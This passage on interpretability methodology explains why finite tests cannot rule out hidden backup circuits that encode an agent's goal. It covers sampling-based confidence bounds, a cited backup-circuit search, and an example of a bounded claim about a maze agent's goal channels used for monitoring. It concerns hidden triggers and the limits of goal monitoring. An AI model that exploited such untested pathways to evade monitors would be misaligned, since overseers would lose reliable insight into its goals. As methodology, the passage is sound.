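Suppose an experimenter removes A and B and the agent stands still. A third controller might still exist that responds only when A is weakened by half, or only in a room that nobody has tried. GPT-2 small's 144 heads alone form about 2 × 10⁴³ different groups, and an experimenter can set each head's output to countless values on countless inputs. For any finite list of tests, someone could describe a network that passes them all and has one more controller, triggered only by an untested case. Earlier work cited by Makou and colleagues also shows that, when components are redundant, a small set can account for the whole measured effect and still omit some contributors.

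Random sampling can quantify part of the uncertainty. If the agent pursues the expected target in all of n randomly chosen situations, the experimenter can say with 95% confidence that it fails to do so in fewer than about 3/n of situations of that kind. For n = 300, the limit is about 1%. The limit doesn't apply to other kinds of situation, such as rooms without the red sign if every sampled room had one.

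*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* shows how to report a search for backup circuits. In four models, researchers removed the smallest circuit that scored at least 0.85 on their measure, then repeated the same search on the remaining connections. The best replacements scored near zero. The paper limits its conclusion to this search method and lists what the search could have missed, such as a backup that would appear only with a different search objective or different data.

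A bounded claim about an agent's goal could take the same form. For an imaginary maze agent, it might read:

In mazes of up to 13×13 squares, these channels carry the target's position. Copying in their natural activity for a new target position has 90% of the effect of moving the target there. When the channels' activity is replaced with their activity from a maze without a target, the agent wanders but can still avoid walls. A search using the same replacement covered every other single channel and pair in that layer and later ones, and found none that restored pursuit of the target. The search did not cover larger groups, partial weakening or mazes with more than one target.

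This would support using the channels to monitor the agent in mazes like those tested, but it would not justify deleting them and assuming that no other part of the agent encodes the goal.
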